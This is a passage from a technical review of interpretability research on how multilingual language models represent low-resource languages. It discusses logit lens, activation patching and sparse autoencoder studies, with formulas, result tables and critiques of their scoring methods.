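*Getting More from Less* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports no English words in the middle layers of Qwen1.5, which was trained on large amounts of both Chinese and English. The English pivot is therefore a common result of English-heavy training rather than a general property of multilingual models.

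### What appears for languages with little text

Wendler and colleagues repeated their tests in Estonian with Llama 2 7B. They call Estonian low-resource, although it is high-resource under the NLLB rule. Only one of their 99 Estonian words was a single token.

In the translation task, the middle layers still decoded to the correct English word and the final layers switched to Estonian, but the model answered correctly much less often than in the better-resourced languages. In the cloze task, it never answered correctly. The probability of a correct answer was slightly above zero in the middle layers, where the lens decodes to English, and zero at the end. The test may explain part of this failure, because GPT-4 wrote the cloze sentences and the scoring did not accept synonyms.

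In the repetition task, Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese had. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shortage of single-token words forces the model to go through English, since Estonian had the fewest. Copying may need so little understanding that the model can skip the shared concept space. The scoring may also favour Estonian, because it counts single letters that begin the word, which a model can predict without recognising the whole word.

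*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to Gemma 2 9B as it translated words from French into Malayalam and Tamil. English words appeared from the middle layers almost to the end, while tokens in the Malayalam or Tamil script appeared only from layer 40 of 42.

These results don't establish whether English appears later for low-resource languages. The switch to Malayalam and Tamil came very late, but Llama 2 also switched to Chinese only in the last few layers, and the two models are too different for a close comparison. A fair test would give one model the same words in French, Estonian and Malayalam and record the layer at which the English score first exceeds a fixed threshold.

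English appears more faintly in the Estonian cloze task, but the score cannot show why. $S_\ell(m)$ counts only the tokens of the correct answer, so the English score would be near zero whether the middle layers yielded "ball" instead of "flower" or nothing readable. The entropy of the probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread, could separate the two cases. If the score were low, low entropy would suggest that the layers strongly favored a wrong word, and high entropy would suggest that they favored no word. In Llama 2, entropy was about 14 bits in the early layers, close to the maximum of 15, and 1 to 2 bits once English dominated.

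Another way to detect wrong words is to restrict the possible answers. Zhang and colleagues had Mistral 7B label product reviews as positive or negative in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. The correct label appeared in English first, and the wrong English label had almost no probability. After they trained the model to translate 10,000 Swahili and 10,000 Hindi questions into English, the correct English label became more probable in the middle layers, which they interpret as better alignment with English. But training a model to write English could also make that label more probable without improving how the model represents other languages. The lens results cover only Chinese, Japanese and Russian, so they do not show whether the English label also became more probable for Swahili or Hindi reviews.

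### Words that the vocabulary does not contain

The lens can only return tokens from the model's output vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and most Estonian words are not among them. Even if a hidden state represented a concept in a specifically Estonian way, the lens would return an English word, a word fragment or an unrelated token. The lens therefore favors English, in which many words are single tokens.

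Vocabulary differences also complicate comparisons between models. Swallow has about 43,000 tokens, LLM-jp has about 97,000, and Chinese-LLaMA-2 added about 20,000 to the Llama 2 vocabulary, so these models can express more Japanese or Chinese words in one or two tokens. Some of the Japanese and Chinese that the logit lens shows in their middle layers may come from this larger choice of tokens rather than from a change in how the models represent meaning.

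### A Hindi word in six pieces

The Hindi word for "door", *darwaza*, is usually spelled with six Devanagari characters, which correspond roughly to d, r, w, a, z and a. Llama 2 has a token for each character but none for the whole word, so it needs six steps to write it.

Suppose that, at some layer, the lens gives each token the model needs next a probability of 0.6. In a prompt that asks for the English word, "door" needs a single token and scores 0.6. In a prompt that asks for the Hindi word, the score depends on the method:

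| Method | English "door" | Hindi *darwaza* |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the whole word as one token | 0.6 | 0 |
| Multiply the probabilities of all pieces | 0.6 | $0.6^6\approx 0.05$ |
| Use only the first piece | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first method doesn't detect the Hindi word at any layer, even if the model goes on to write it correctly. Zhong and colleagues use the second method, which suits their two-character Japanese words but gives longer sequences lower scores. If a study ignores scores below 0.1, as Trinley and colleagues do to avoid false matches, the Hindi word again counts as absent. Each of its six pieces would need a probability of about 0.68 for the word to reach 0.1.

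Using only the first piece of each word gives Hindi the same score as English, but that score no longer identifies the word. The Hindi words for door (*darvaza*), lentils (*dal*), heart (*dil*) and ten (*das*) all begin with the same character, so a model about to write "lentils" would appear to be predicting "door".

The problem gets worse when the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks characters into bytes. Computers usually store each Devanagari character as three bytes, and the first byte is the same for all of them and for Malayalam, Tamil and Thai characters. A score based on that byte would count almost any word in these languages as correct. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) note in *The Latin Substrate* that newer tokenisers, such as Llama 3's, split Devanagari into bytes. They used the older Llama 2 13B for their illustration because Llama 3's lens output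 is too fragmented to read.

### Latin letters inside non-Latin scripts

For languages not written in Latin script, the middle layers sometimes yield the right word in Latin letters. When Llama 2 7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, Saji and colleagues saw fragments such as "aza" in layers 20 to 29, before the Devanagari characters appeared. Counting only English words and Devanagari characters would miss these fragments.

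In the last ten layers of Gemma 2 9B, the logit lens sometimes gives a probability above 0.1 to pieces of the romanised word, meaning its spelling in Latin letters. This happens for Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not for Chinese. At any layer, it happens in at most about 1% of cases at the first token of a word, compared with up to about 20% at the last token for most languages. Studies that examine only the first token, as Wendler and colleagues do, would therefore find almost no romanisation.

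Saji and colleagues also used activation patching to compare Hindi input in Devanagari with Hindi input in Latin letters. Patching had nearly the same effect on the output for both scripts, which suggests that the model represents the concept similarly in both.

Gurgurov and colleagues extended the work to transliteration by asking five models to rewrite about 130 Malayalam words in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek script without translating them. As Llama 2 13B rewrote *kaduva*, the Malayalam word for "tiger", in Devanagari, the romanised pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared between layers 20 and 40. Romanised pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five target scripts, and more often than in the earlier translation and cloze tests, although neither the input nor the output was in Latin script.

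They explain this by proposing that Latin script is the default of these models and that other scripts need a specific mechanism. To test this, they looked for attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, that affect the choice of script. They gave Llama 3.1 8B romanised Hindi prompts and replaced the output of five heads with output recorded from Devanagari prompts. The model then answered in Devanagari every time, whereas doing the same with five random heads had no effect. Switching off the ten most important heads made 20% of the answers to Devanagari prompts come out in Latin script, but never turned a romanised answer into Devanagari.

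This is stronger evidence than the lens output because it comes from changing the model's computation. However, it concerns the choice of script and doesn't prove that the model needs the romanised fragments to reach its answer. As with English words, Latin fragments may just be the nearest available tokens. The effect may also be weaker for languages that people seldom write in Latin letters. Gurgurov and colleagues chose languages with established romanised spellings and warn that others may behave differently. Saji and colleagues found similar fragments for Amharic, which Llama 3.1 8B aligns poorly with English, but they looked only at individual examples.

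### Layers that were never trained to be read

Training does not require the hidden states before the last layer to make sense when passed through the model's output step. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore analyse only the last ten layers and treat the lens output as a sign of what researchers can decode, not of what causes the answer.

The logit lens can miss information that a model's hidden states contain. Wendler and colleagues found no sensible words with the lens in the first half of Llama 2's layers. But when Dumas and colleagues patched hidden states in Llama 2 7B, they found usable information about the output language from layer 12 onward, where the lens shows almost nothing. A model may likewise have a usable representation of low-resource input even if the answer never appears in the lens.

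One remedy is the tuned lens, which adds a small trained map to each layer so that its hidden states predict the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues and Saji and colleagues both chose not to use it, because a map trained to predict a final Chinese word would learn to turn an English-looking hidden state into Chinese, erasing the effect they wanted to study. For Estonian, the map would also learn to reproduce final answers that are often wrong.

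Activation patching avoids both problems. Researchers could copy the hidden state from an Estonian prompt into a prompt that asks for an answer in English. If the model then produces the right English word, the concept was present in the Estonian hidden state, whether or not an Estonian token exists for it.

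## Understanding a low-resource language and writing in it

A model that gives a wrong answer in Marathi may have failed at one of two points. It may not have understood the input, so its hidden states never reached the right part of the shared concept space. Or the middle layers may have found the right concept, but the late layers failed to turn it into a Marathi word. Translating the question into English first helps a model that cannot read Marathi, and translating its English answer into Marathi helps one that cannot write it. Tests on single words suggest that writing is the bigger problem for most low-resource languages, but a model that is very weak in a language can also fail to understand the input.

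### Translating 400 words into 36 languages

*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* tests this split most directly. It uses word translation because the task requires little besides recognising a meaning and expressing it in another language. It tests two models with 8 billion parameters: Aya 23, tuned to follow instructions in 23 languages, and Llama 3.1, tuned in eight.

The dataset was built from 400 common English words, 100 each of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, with translations and synonyms collected from Google Translate. Each prompt was an English request for a one-word translation from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into one of 36 languages, which makes 108 language pairs. Neither model officially supports Telugu or ten other target languages, including Marathi, Swahili, Nepali, Tamil, Amharic and Yoruba.

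The researchers used the logit lens to read a model's last ten layers as it answered. A layer counted as having found the concept if it gave a correct translation in any language except the source language. For example, when a model translated the Hindi word for "animal" into Turkish, one late layer gave the Korean word. Korean was the wrong language, but the word shows that the model had understood the Hindi.

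From these readings, the researchers calculated how much of the failure came from writing. Let $A(x)$ be 1 if any layer before the last gives a correct translation of word $x$, and 0 otherwise. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the final answer is a correct word in the target language. The translation loss is the number of words that the model understood minus the number it translated correctly:

$$\text{TL}=\sum_x\bigl(A(x)-F(x)\bigr)$$

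Dividing by the number of wrong final answers gives the share of all failures that come from writing:

$$\text{TLP}=\frac{\text{TL}}{\sum_x\bigl(1-F(x)\bigr)}$$

Suppose the right concept appears for 300 of the 400 words, but only 160 final answers are correct. The translation loss is 140 of the 240 failures, so writing accounts for 58% of them. In the other 42%, the model never found the concept, or at least the lens did not show it.

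The calculation assumes that a correct answer passes through the middle layers before it reaches the output. This held for about 92% of the correct final answers, which had already appeared in an earlier layer in a language other than the target.

### How often writing is the problem

Writing accounted for more than half of the failures in 65% of the language pairs for Aya 23 and 78% for Llama 3.1. Excluding pairs with Telugu as the source or English as the target raises these figures to 100% and 90%. English targets differ because these models often already have the English word in their middle layers, so little translation remains.

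The table gives averages over the 36 target languages:

| Source language | Aya 23: concept found | Aya 23: failures due to writing | Llama 3.1: correct answers | Llama 3.1: failures due to writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 71.6% | 39.8% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 76.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 25.3% | 17.5% | 31.6% | 52.1% |

Using Telugu instead of Spanish as the source language lowers Llama 3.1's accuracy by about eight points, but the choice of target language matters far more. Final accuracy had a standard deviation of 21 to 29 points across target languages, but the share of words for which the models found the concept varied much less. A model may therefore understand a language tolerably well and still be unable to write in it.

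When the target language was French or Indonesian, correct answers in that language replaced correct answers in other languages over the last few layers. With Marathi as the target, the correct answers in other languages also disappeared, but few correct Marathi words replaced them. In translation from Spanish into Marathi, 91.1% of Llama 3.1's failures came from writing the Marathi.

Official support seems to matter less than the amount of text in the training data. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Indonesian but handled it much like the languages it does support. Aya 23 supports Greek but often failed to write in it. The layer at which a model switched into the target language was unrelated to final accuracy across the language pairs, so switching earlier didn't help.

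### When the model does not understand the word

Telugu is the clearest case of failure to understand the input. Aya 23 found the right concept for only about a quarter of the Telugu words, compared with more than four fifths of the Spanish ones. When it translated from Telugu into Cebuano, it failed to find the concept for 74% of the words. It also failed to translate nearly all the rest, but these made up only a small share of the failures.

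A low share of failures due to writing can therefore mean either that the model writes the target language well or that it understands so little of the source that its writing hardly affects the result. The share is only informative alongside the percentage of concepts found.

The logit lens might have missed concepts that Aya 23 had recognised, but that alone cannot explain this result, because Aya 23 also gave few correct final answers when translating from Telugu into French, a language it writes well. The problem must have arisen before Aya 23 had to produce the French word.

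Llama 3.1 handled Telugu similarly to Hindi and Spanish, although it officially supports fewer languages than Aya 23. A model that supports more languages can therefore be much worse at understanding a particular unsupported language than a model that supports fewer.

### The languages of the intermediate answers

English was the most common language of the correct intermediate answers, but accounted for only 30.7% of them in Aya 23 and 48.5% in Llama 3.1. Most of the rest were in other well-resourced languages, and low-resource languages rarely appeared. When a model translated the Spanish "piso" (floor) into Uzbek, an earlier layer produced the Persian word, and for "lento" (slow) it produced the Vietnamese word.

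Wendler and colleagues compared only English with the target language, so they could not have seen most of these answers. The mix of languages stayed much the same for every target language until the last few layers. This is consistent with a shared concept space that lies closest to the languages with the most training text, rather than an English one. The figures are rough because many words have the same spelling in several languages.

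### Limits of the word test

The scoring makes writing look harder for some languages than for others. A final answer must exactly match a word on the target language's list, which has about 13 accepted words per concept for Russian and Romanian, between one and two for Swahili and Catalan, and one for Telugu and Amharic. A correct Amharic synonym that isn't on the list therefore counts as a failure to write Amharic. But in the earlier layers, a match with any of about 200 words from 35 languages is enough.

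Both rules inflate the share of failures attributed to writing, and the short lists do so mainly for low-resource languages. Aya 23's highest share, 82.3%, was for translation from Spanish into Catalan. Catalan is closely related to Spanish and high-resource under the NLLB rule, so missing synonyms may explain much of that figure. They are less likely to explain a near-total failure such as Telugu to Cebuano. Speakers checked the lists only for Polish and Turkish, where the lists were good. Having speakers of Amharic or Marathi judge the final answers would show how large the effect is.

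The two steps are also less separate than the calculation suggests. Given the same Spanish words, Aya 23 found the concept 32.9 percentage points more often when the target language was English than when it was Amharic. With Hindi input, the difference between English and Japanese was 12 points. If understanding were independent of the target language, the model would find the concept about equally often for each target. The researchers conclude that asking for a low-resource language also makes the model worse at working out the answer, so a gap would remain even if it wrote the language perfectly.

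The decoding method may explain part of the difference. When a word has several tokens, the researchers add the final layer's output token to the prompt before they read the earlier layers again. If that token is a fragment of Amharic, the earlier layers must continue from it, which may hide a concept that would otherwise have been readable.

The researchers also stress that they tested only single words. In a sentence, a model has to choose word order and grammar as well as vocabulary, and it may work out the meaning piece by piece. In the few sentences they decoded, the late layers mixed English with the target language, so there was no clear point where the model finished working out the content and began translating. Worked examples in the prompt or further training on the task could also change the share of each type of failure.

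### English first, the requested language later

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) uses activation patching to find out when a model determines the content of its answer and when it determines the language. The main model studied was Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B.

They looked for sentences in FLORES+ that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another. It might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English, for instance, but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then changed the hidden state of the last prompt token in the failing run, one layer at a time, in four ways:

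- They copied the state from the successful translation of the same sentence, which carries both its content and the output language.
- They copied the state from a different sentence in the successful direction, which carries the same output language but the wrong content.
- They copied the average state of all the successful runs, which contains little about any one sentence.
- They kept the failing run's own state and added the difference between the average successful state and the average failing state.

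In the pairs where the successful direction was into English, changes before layer 15 had almost no effect. At layer 15, the four methods raised the output's similarity to the English reference translation by only 6 to 8 points on chrF++, a score of up to 100 based on shared character sequences. At layer 16, all four began to turn the output into English, and the gain rose to 28 to 32 points. Copying the state from the wrong sentence worked as well as copying it from the right one, so at layer 16 the copied state supplied the language but not the content.

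Whether the copied state came from the right sentence began to matter one layer later. This was clearest when both directions translated into the same language, such as Kashmiri into English and Hindi into English, because only the content could change. At layer 17, copying the state from the right sentence improved the translation by 1.8 points, while copying it from the wrong sentence made it worse by 2.4 points.

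When the successful translation direction was into Chinese, Hindi or Russian, the output usually changed language even later, at layers 22 to 24, and did so less often. Copying states from translations into Chinese turned 44% of the Khmer outputs into Chinese. The effect was much smaller between closely related languages, at 12% for Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish and 8% for Ukrainian and Russian.

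Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model first defaults to English, or another well-resourced language in Latin script, and replaces that default later. The switch at layer 16 does not establish a default by itself, because the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, but states from prompts that asked for other languages did not have the same effect at that layer. Logit lens results also support the conclusion. In translations from English into Russian, Cyrillic characters had a probability of at most 0.10 up to layer 23, then 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at the end.

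The order was the same in two other models:

| Model | Number of layers | English default | Content | Specific language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama 3.1, the switch to English built up over several layers, so the boundary between language and content is less sharp. The order also fits the patching results of Dumas and colleagues for Llama 2, where the output language was Italian, a well-resourced language in Latin script.

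For a low-resource language, this order means the model must move away from English in its last layers, where *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* also locates most of the failures. Kashmiri was an exception, as all four methods overrode it at the same layer, 17. Qian and Scherrer suggest that the model represents Kashmiri so weakly that almost any other state displaces it. When Gemma translated English into Kashmiri, a language identifier labelled 91.8% of the outputs as Hindi. The model may have written Hindi, or the identifier may have confused the two languages, since both were written in Devanagari.

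Qian and Scherrer also used Belebele, a reading test where the model answers with a single letter, so wrong answers cannot come from poor writing. They chose 943 questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language but not in another, such as Hindi and Nepali or Chinese and Khmer. Copying the state from the successful run into the failing one gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. States from other questions never did better than guessing. The successful runs therefore held the answer by layer 17, and the failing runs presumably did not. These are failures of understanding, but the experiment does not show how common they are, because Qian and Scherrer selected only questions that the model had failed in one of the languages.

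Copying only the last token's state also limits what the experiment can show. The name of the requested language stays in the prompt, where later layers can still read it. This may be why the model kept writing Nynorsk after receiving a state from a translation into Swedish.

### The right answer in the wrong language

If English is the default, a model that fails to switch to another language should answer correctly but in English. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) measured this by scoring the correctness and the language of each answer separately for two multilingual models, Qwen3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B, in English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

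Accuracy alone does not show whether a model answers in the right language. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen answered 51.8% of the questions correctly when the whole prompt was in the test language, and 45.2% of its answers were in that language. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in the test language, accuracy rose to 60.5%, but only 8.4% of the answers were in the right language. On the reading test XQuAD, by contrast, BLOOM gave 98.3% of its answers in the right language but scored only 4.2 out of 100 for content.

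Tamo and colleagues then retrained only the last two layers of Qwen, about 5% of its parameters, on questions from five business subjects with worked solutions in the right language. With English instructions, the share of MMLU answers in the right language rose from 8.4% to 99.6% on subjects outside the training set, and accuracy rose from 60.5% to 74.4%. Retraining the whole model gave similar results (99.9% and 78.8%). Retraining randomly chosen layers also produced answers in the right language, but only 1.7% of them were correct.

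This is good evidence that the last layers control the output language. Tamo and colleagues also report that similarity between languages in the middle layers stayed the same after the training. Their method guarantees this, because the layers they did not retrain compute the same hidden states for the same prompt.

None of the six languages is low-resource in the sense that matters here. Qwen could already write French and Hindi, and the training mostly taught it to do so when asked. A model that cannot write Marathi lacks the words, and a small amount of training in the last layers would probably not be enough to teach them.

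### Reading in 16 languages and answering in English

Da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, measured understanding alone by always asking questions and having models answer in English, which the models write well. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, read the same article in different languages. The 16 target languages ranged from Icelandic and Basque to Fon (spoken in Benin), Aymara and Ayacucho Quechua. Portuguese was the well-resourced comparison.

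The main score was the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, from 0 to 1, on questions that required inference or a grasp of the whole article. The average was 0.456 for English articles and 0.078 (about 17%) lower for the 16 target languages. Portuguese, which has plenty of text, scored 0.061 below English, nearly four fifths of that gap. The target languages averaged 0.016 below Portuguese, or about 4% of the Portuguese score.

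The averages don't show the large differences between languages. The models scored 0.059 lower on Ayacucho Quechua, 0.048 lower on Aymara and 0.043 lower on Fon than on Portuguese. They scored 0.016 higher on Swahili than on Portuguese. Gaps tended to be larger for languages in the lower classes defined by Joshi and colleagues (a rank correlation of −0.59 across 16 languages), but the lowest class contained only Fon.

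The English advantage may come partly from the scoring. A model that reads the English article can reuse its wording, which the reference answer is likely to share. But if it reads the Portuguese version, it has to choose its own English words and may lose points for a correct paraphrase. This would also explain why the gaps were largest on questions about facts stated in the text, where the exact wording counts most. Comparisons with Portuguese largely avoid the problem, because the model has to translate the wording in both cases.

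Human ratings support the direction of the gap but give weaker evidence of its size. Raters compared two English answers to the same question without knowing which language the model had read for each. They preferred the answer based on the better-resourced language in 61.6% of 138 clear choices, but they agreed poorly when they scored single answers.

The articles are publications of Jehovah's Witnesses, which teams of translators produce from English originals in many languages, so da Silva and Eicher could include languages such as Fon without relying on machine translation. However, models may have been trained on the same publications, which could be a sizeable part of their training text in languages with very little of it. The test could then overestimate how well models understand other kinds of text. The languages ranked similarly on FLORES-200 (a rank correlation of about 0.79),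 so the choice of texts does not seem to explain which languages do badly.

Because every answer was in English, the study does not show whether the models can write Fon or Aymara. Its small gaps are consistent with the large losses in word translation, since a model may understand most of an Aymara article and still be unable to answer in Aymara.

### When English is not the best language

Models do not always score highest in English when the whole test is in one language. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 short puzzles such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", then asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native-speaker linguists adapted the 40 puzzles from English into 11 other languages. The models answered in one word, so the test required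 almost no writing. Forty native speakers of each language answered the same questions.

These are the estimated accuracies for half of the languages:

| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
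| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

English ranked sixth of 12 languages in GPT-4o and eighth in DeepSeek-V3, and was level with the best languages in Grok-3. Accuracy was higher in languages whose vocabulary is close to that of Spanish, while closeness to English had a weak or even negative effect. Moskvina and colleagues suspect that how models split text into tokens suits some languages better than others, but they did not test this.

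The result is compatible with the logit lens showing English words in the middle layers, because a model can represent concepts close to English words and still make more mistakes with English grammar. The test covers only one sentence pattern, and the three models are no longer the newest, so the languages may rank differently in current models.

The Japanese result is the hardest to explain by a lack of text. The models scored close to chance in Japanese, although it has far more digital text than Catalan. Native speakers did better in Japanese than in any other language, so the puzzles were clear. Moskvina and colleagues found that the number of speakers mattered mainly for languages in non-Latin scripts, but speaker numbers are a poor stand-in for training text. Japanese was also one of the languages that stayed partly separate when Tezuka and Inoue plotted the hidden states of Llama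 3 8B. DeepSeek-V3's weights are public, so researchers could check whether its Japanese hidden states are similarly separate and whether moving them closer to the Spanish ones improves its answers.

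## Shared and language-specific features in sparse dictionaries

Activation patching usually copies a whole hidden state, so it does not show which parts of that state languages share. A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into features, so researchers can check which languages activate each feature. They have found some features that respond to many languages, mostly in the early and middle layers, and others that respond to a single language, mostly in the later layers. The clearest sign of a gap for low-resource languages comes from Marathi and Malayalam in Gemma-2-2B, where features were much less active than in English. However, the researchers chose the test phrases in a way that favoured English, so part of that gap would appear in any other language.

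### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of a finished language model. Its encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a long list of activations $z$, one for each feature:

$$z=\text{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive activation. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of directions $d_j$, one per feature, each multiplied by its activation:

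$$\hat h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ and the directions $d_j$ are all learned. The directions together form the dictionary.

A dictionary has many more features than the hidden state has dimensions, so the network could easily rebuild every hidden state using thousands of meaningless features at once. A sparsity rule prevents this. The original version adds a penalty to the training objective:

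$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The larger $\lambda$ is, the fewer features the network uses. Two newer versions limit the number directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU autoencoder sets an activation to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature. One set of dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 features per layer for vectors of 2,048 numbers, but at most 32 features can be active on any token.

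Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable property. The hidden state of the Hindi word *darwaza* would then be the sum of a "door" feature and a "Hindi" feature, much like the concept and language parts that Dumas and colleagues proposed. If the model represented the word poorly, the "door" feature might be weak or inactive, or a different feature might take its place.

A sparse dictionary's reconstruction $\hat h$ never matches the hidden state $h$ exactly, and comparing features misses everything in the difference $h - \hat h$. A dictionary trained mostly on English may lose more of a Malayalam hidden state than of an English one.

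### When a feature counts as shared

Most criteria start from how often a feature is active in each language. If feature $j$ is active on a share $p_j^k$ of the tokens in language $k$, dividing by the total over all languages gives a distribution that adds up to 1, and its entropy measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread:

$$q_j^k=\frac{p_j^k}{\sum_{m}p_j^m},\qquad H_j=-\sum_k q_j^k\ln q_j^k$$

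The entropy is 0 if the feature is active in only one language and reaches its maximum, $\ln L$ for $L$ languages, if it is equally active in all of them.

Suppose a feature is active on 30% of English tokens, 20% of Hindi tokens and 5% of Malayalam tokens. Its entropy is 0.92, or 83% of the maximum for three languages, so it looks largely shared. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, add a cut-off, assigning a feature to every language in which it is at least half as frequent as in its most frequent language, so English and Hindi share this feature but Malayalam does not. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) sets the ratio at 0.8, which would make the same feature specific to English.

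Counting tokens also puts languages whose words are split into more tokens at a disadvantage. If each English word is one token and each Hindi word is six, a feature that is active only on the last token of each word is active on every English token but only a sixth of Hindi tokens. The half-frequency rule would call it English-specific even though it responds to every word in both languages.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, use activation strength instead. For each language, they subtract a feature's average activation in the other languages from its average in that language, and select the features with the largest differences. This always yields a top feature for each language, but the feature may not be specific to that language. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was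 also one of the top two Spanish features.

A feature can also appear language-specific because it responds to a script. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites evidence that rewriting text from a non-Latin script in Latin letters activates a largely different set of features. Since the language and meaning of the text don't change, many "Hindi" features may be responding to the Devanagari script.

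### Weaker features in Gemma-2-2B

Sin and colleagues measured how strongly features respond to translations of the same phrase. They used ready-made dictionaries with 16,384 features for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, and built their test phrases in four steps:

1. For each feature, they took English phrases from Neuronpedia, a public database of features and the texts that activate them. They kept phrases that reached at least 80% of the feature's highest recorded activation.
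2. They cut each phrase to seven tokens: the one with the highest activation and three on either side.
3. They used machine translation models to translate these fragments into Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian, and into their five "medium-to-low resource" languages (Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam). This gave about six million phrases.
4. They ran the phrases through the model and averaged each feature's activation over its phrases in each language.

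They then compared the average of the high-resource group with that of the "medium-to-low resource" group:

$$\Delta_l=\frac{\bar A_{\text{high}}-\bar A_{\text{med-low}}}{\bar A_{\text{high}}}\times 100$$

The second group's activations were lower at every layer. The gap was 18.06% at layer 0, peaked at 26.27% at layer 6, fell to about 20.5% in the middle layers and ended at 19.89% at layer 25. Yet cosine similarity to English stayed above 0.7 in most layers, even for Marathi and Malayalam. Sin and colleagues conclude that a model can process languages differently even when their hidden states are similar. This is plausible because crowding among hidden states can raise their cosine similarity, while a feature responds to something more specific.

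The choice of phrases makes the size of the gap unreliable. Each phrase was chosen because it activated its feature unusually strongly in English, so almost any change to it, even an English paraphrase, would lower the activation. No phrases were chosen for their strong effect in Malayalam, so the translations had no similar advantage.

The same problem may affect the comparison between the two groups, because Sin and colleagues list English as high-resource. If the group average includes English, a gap would appear even if the model handled all nine translations equally well. For example, if English activated a feature at strength 1 and every translation at 0.5, the high-resource group would average (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.6 and the other group 0.5. That 17% gap is close to the one measured at layer 0.

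The choice of phrases cannot explain why some translations did much worse than others. Sin and colleagues also calculated the ratio of each language's activations to the English ones, averaged over all layers. The nine averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.57, with Marathi and Malayalam lowest at no more than 0.1. These differences are much larger than the group gap suggests, perhaps because a few strongly active features dominate the group averages.

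Marathi and Malayalam may still have lower scores for reasons other than weak representations. Translation errors can lower both their activations and their cosines. Many early-layer features also respond to particular tokens or letters, which would help explain why the gap already exists at layer 0. A feature for the English token "door" should stay inactive on the Malayalam word for "door", even if the model represents its meaning well.

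A better test would use professionally translated sentences that were not chosen by their activation. It could also select phrases once by their activation in English and once by their activation in Malayalam. If the Malayalam phrases also lost most of their activation when translated into English, the selection would be the main cause of the drop.

### Raising the activations of Malayalam

Sin and colleagues then tried to close the gap by training layers 0 to 20 of the model further. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. At layer 20, the training objective was

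$$|u-v|+\alpha\,\lVert u-u_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2$$

where $u$ is the activation on the English phrase, $v$ the activation on its translation and $u_{\text{orig}}$ the original English activation. The first term brings the two activations together, and the second keeps the English one from changing much. They trained on 4,000 samples from all nine languages, with $\alpha$ set to 1.

Activations at layer 20 rose by 87.69% for Malayalam, 93.87% for Marathi and 86.32% for Hindi. They also rose by about 70% for Russian and 67% for Chinese, while English kept at least 90% of its original activation. The effect on Malayalam test scores was much smaller:

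| Test | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 2,497 | 26.34% | 27.77% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 12,414 | 29.05% | 25.10% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 6,019 | 29.44% | 27.03% |

Sin and colleagues emphasise the gain of 1.44 points on ARC-Challenge, but with 2,497 questions a gain that small could be chance. The losses on the other two tests are larger and come from more questions, so they are more likely to be real. Nearly all the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. By that standard, Gemma-2-2B could hardly do these tasks in Malayalam before the training, and its MMLU score afterwards was no better than guessing.

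The result suggests that activation strength is a poor training target. Training rewards the model for giving a Malayalam phrase the same activation as its English original, but the phrase may be mistranslated, and the model could learn to raise the activation without learning what the words mean. If low activations were only a result of the model knowing little Malayalam, raising them would not teach it more.

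### Where shared and language-specific features occur

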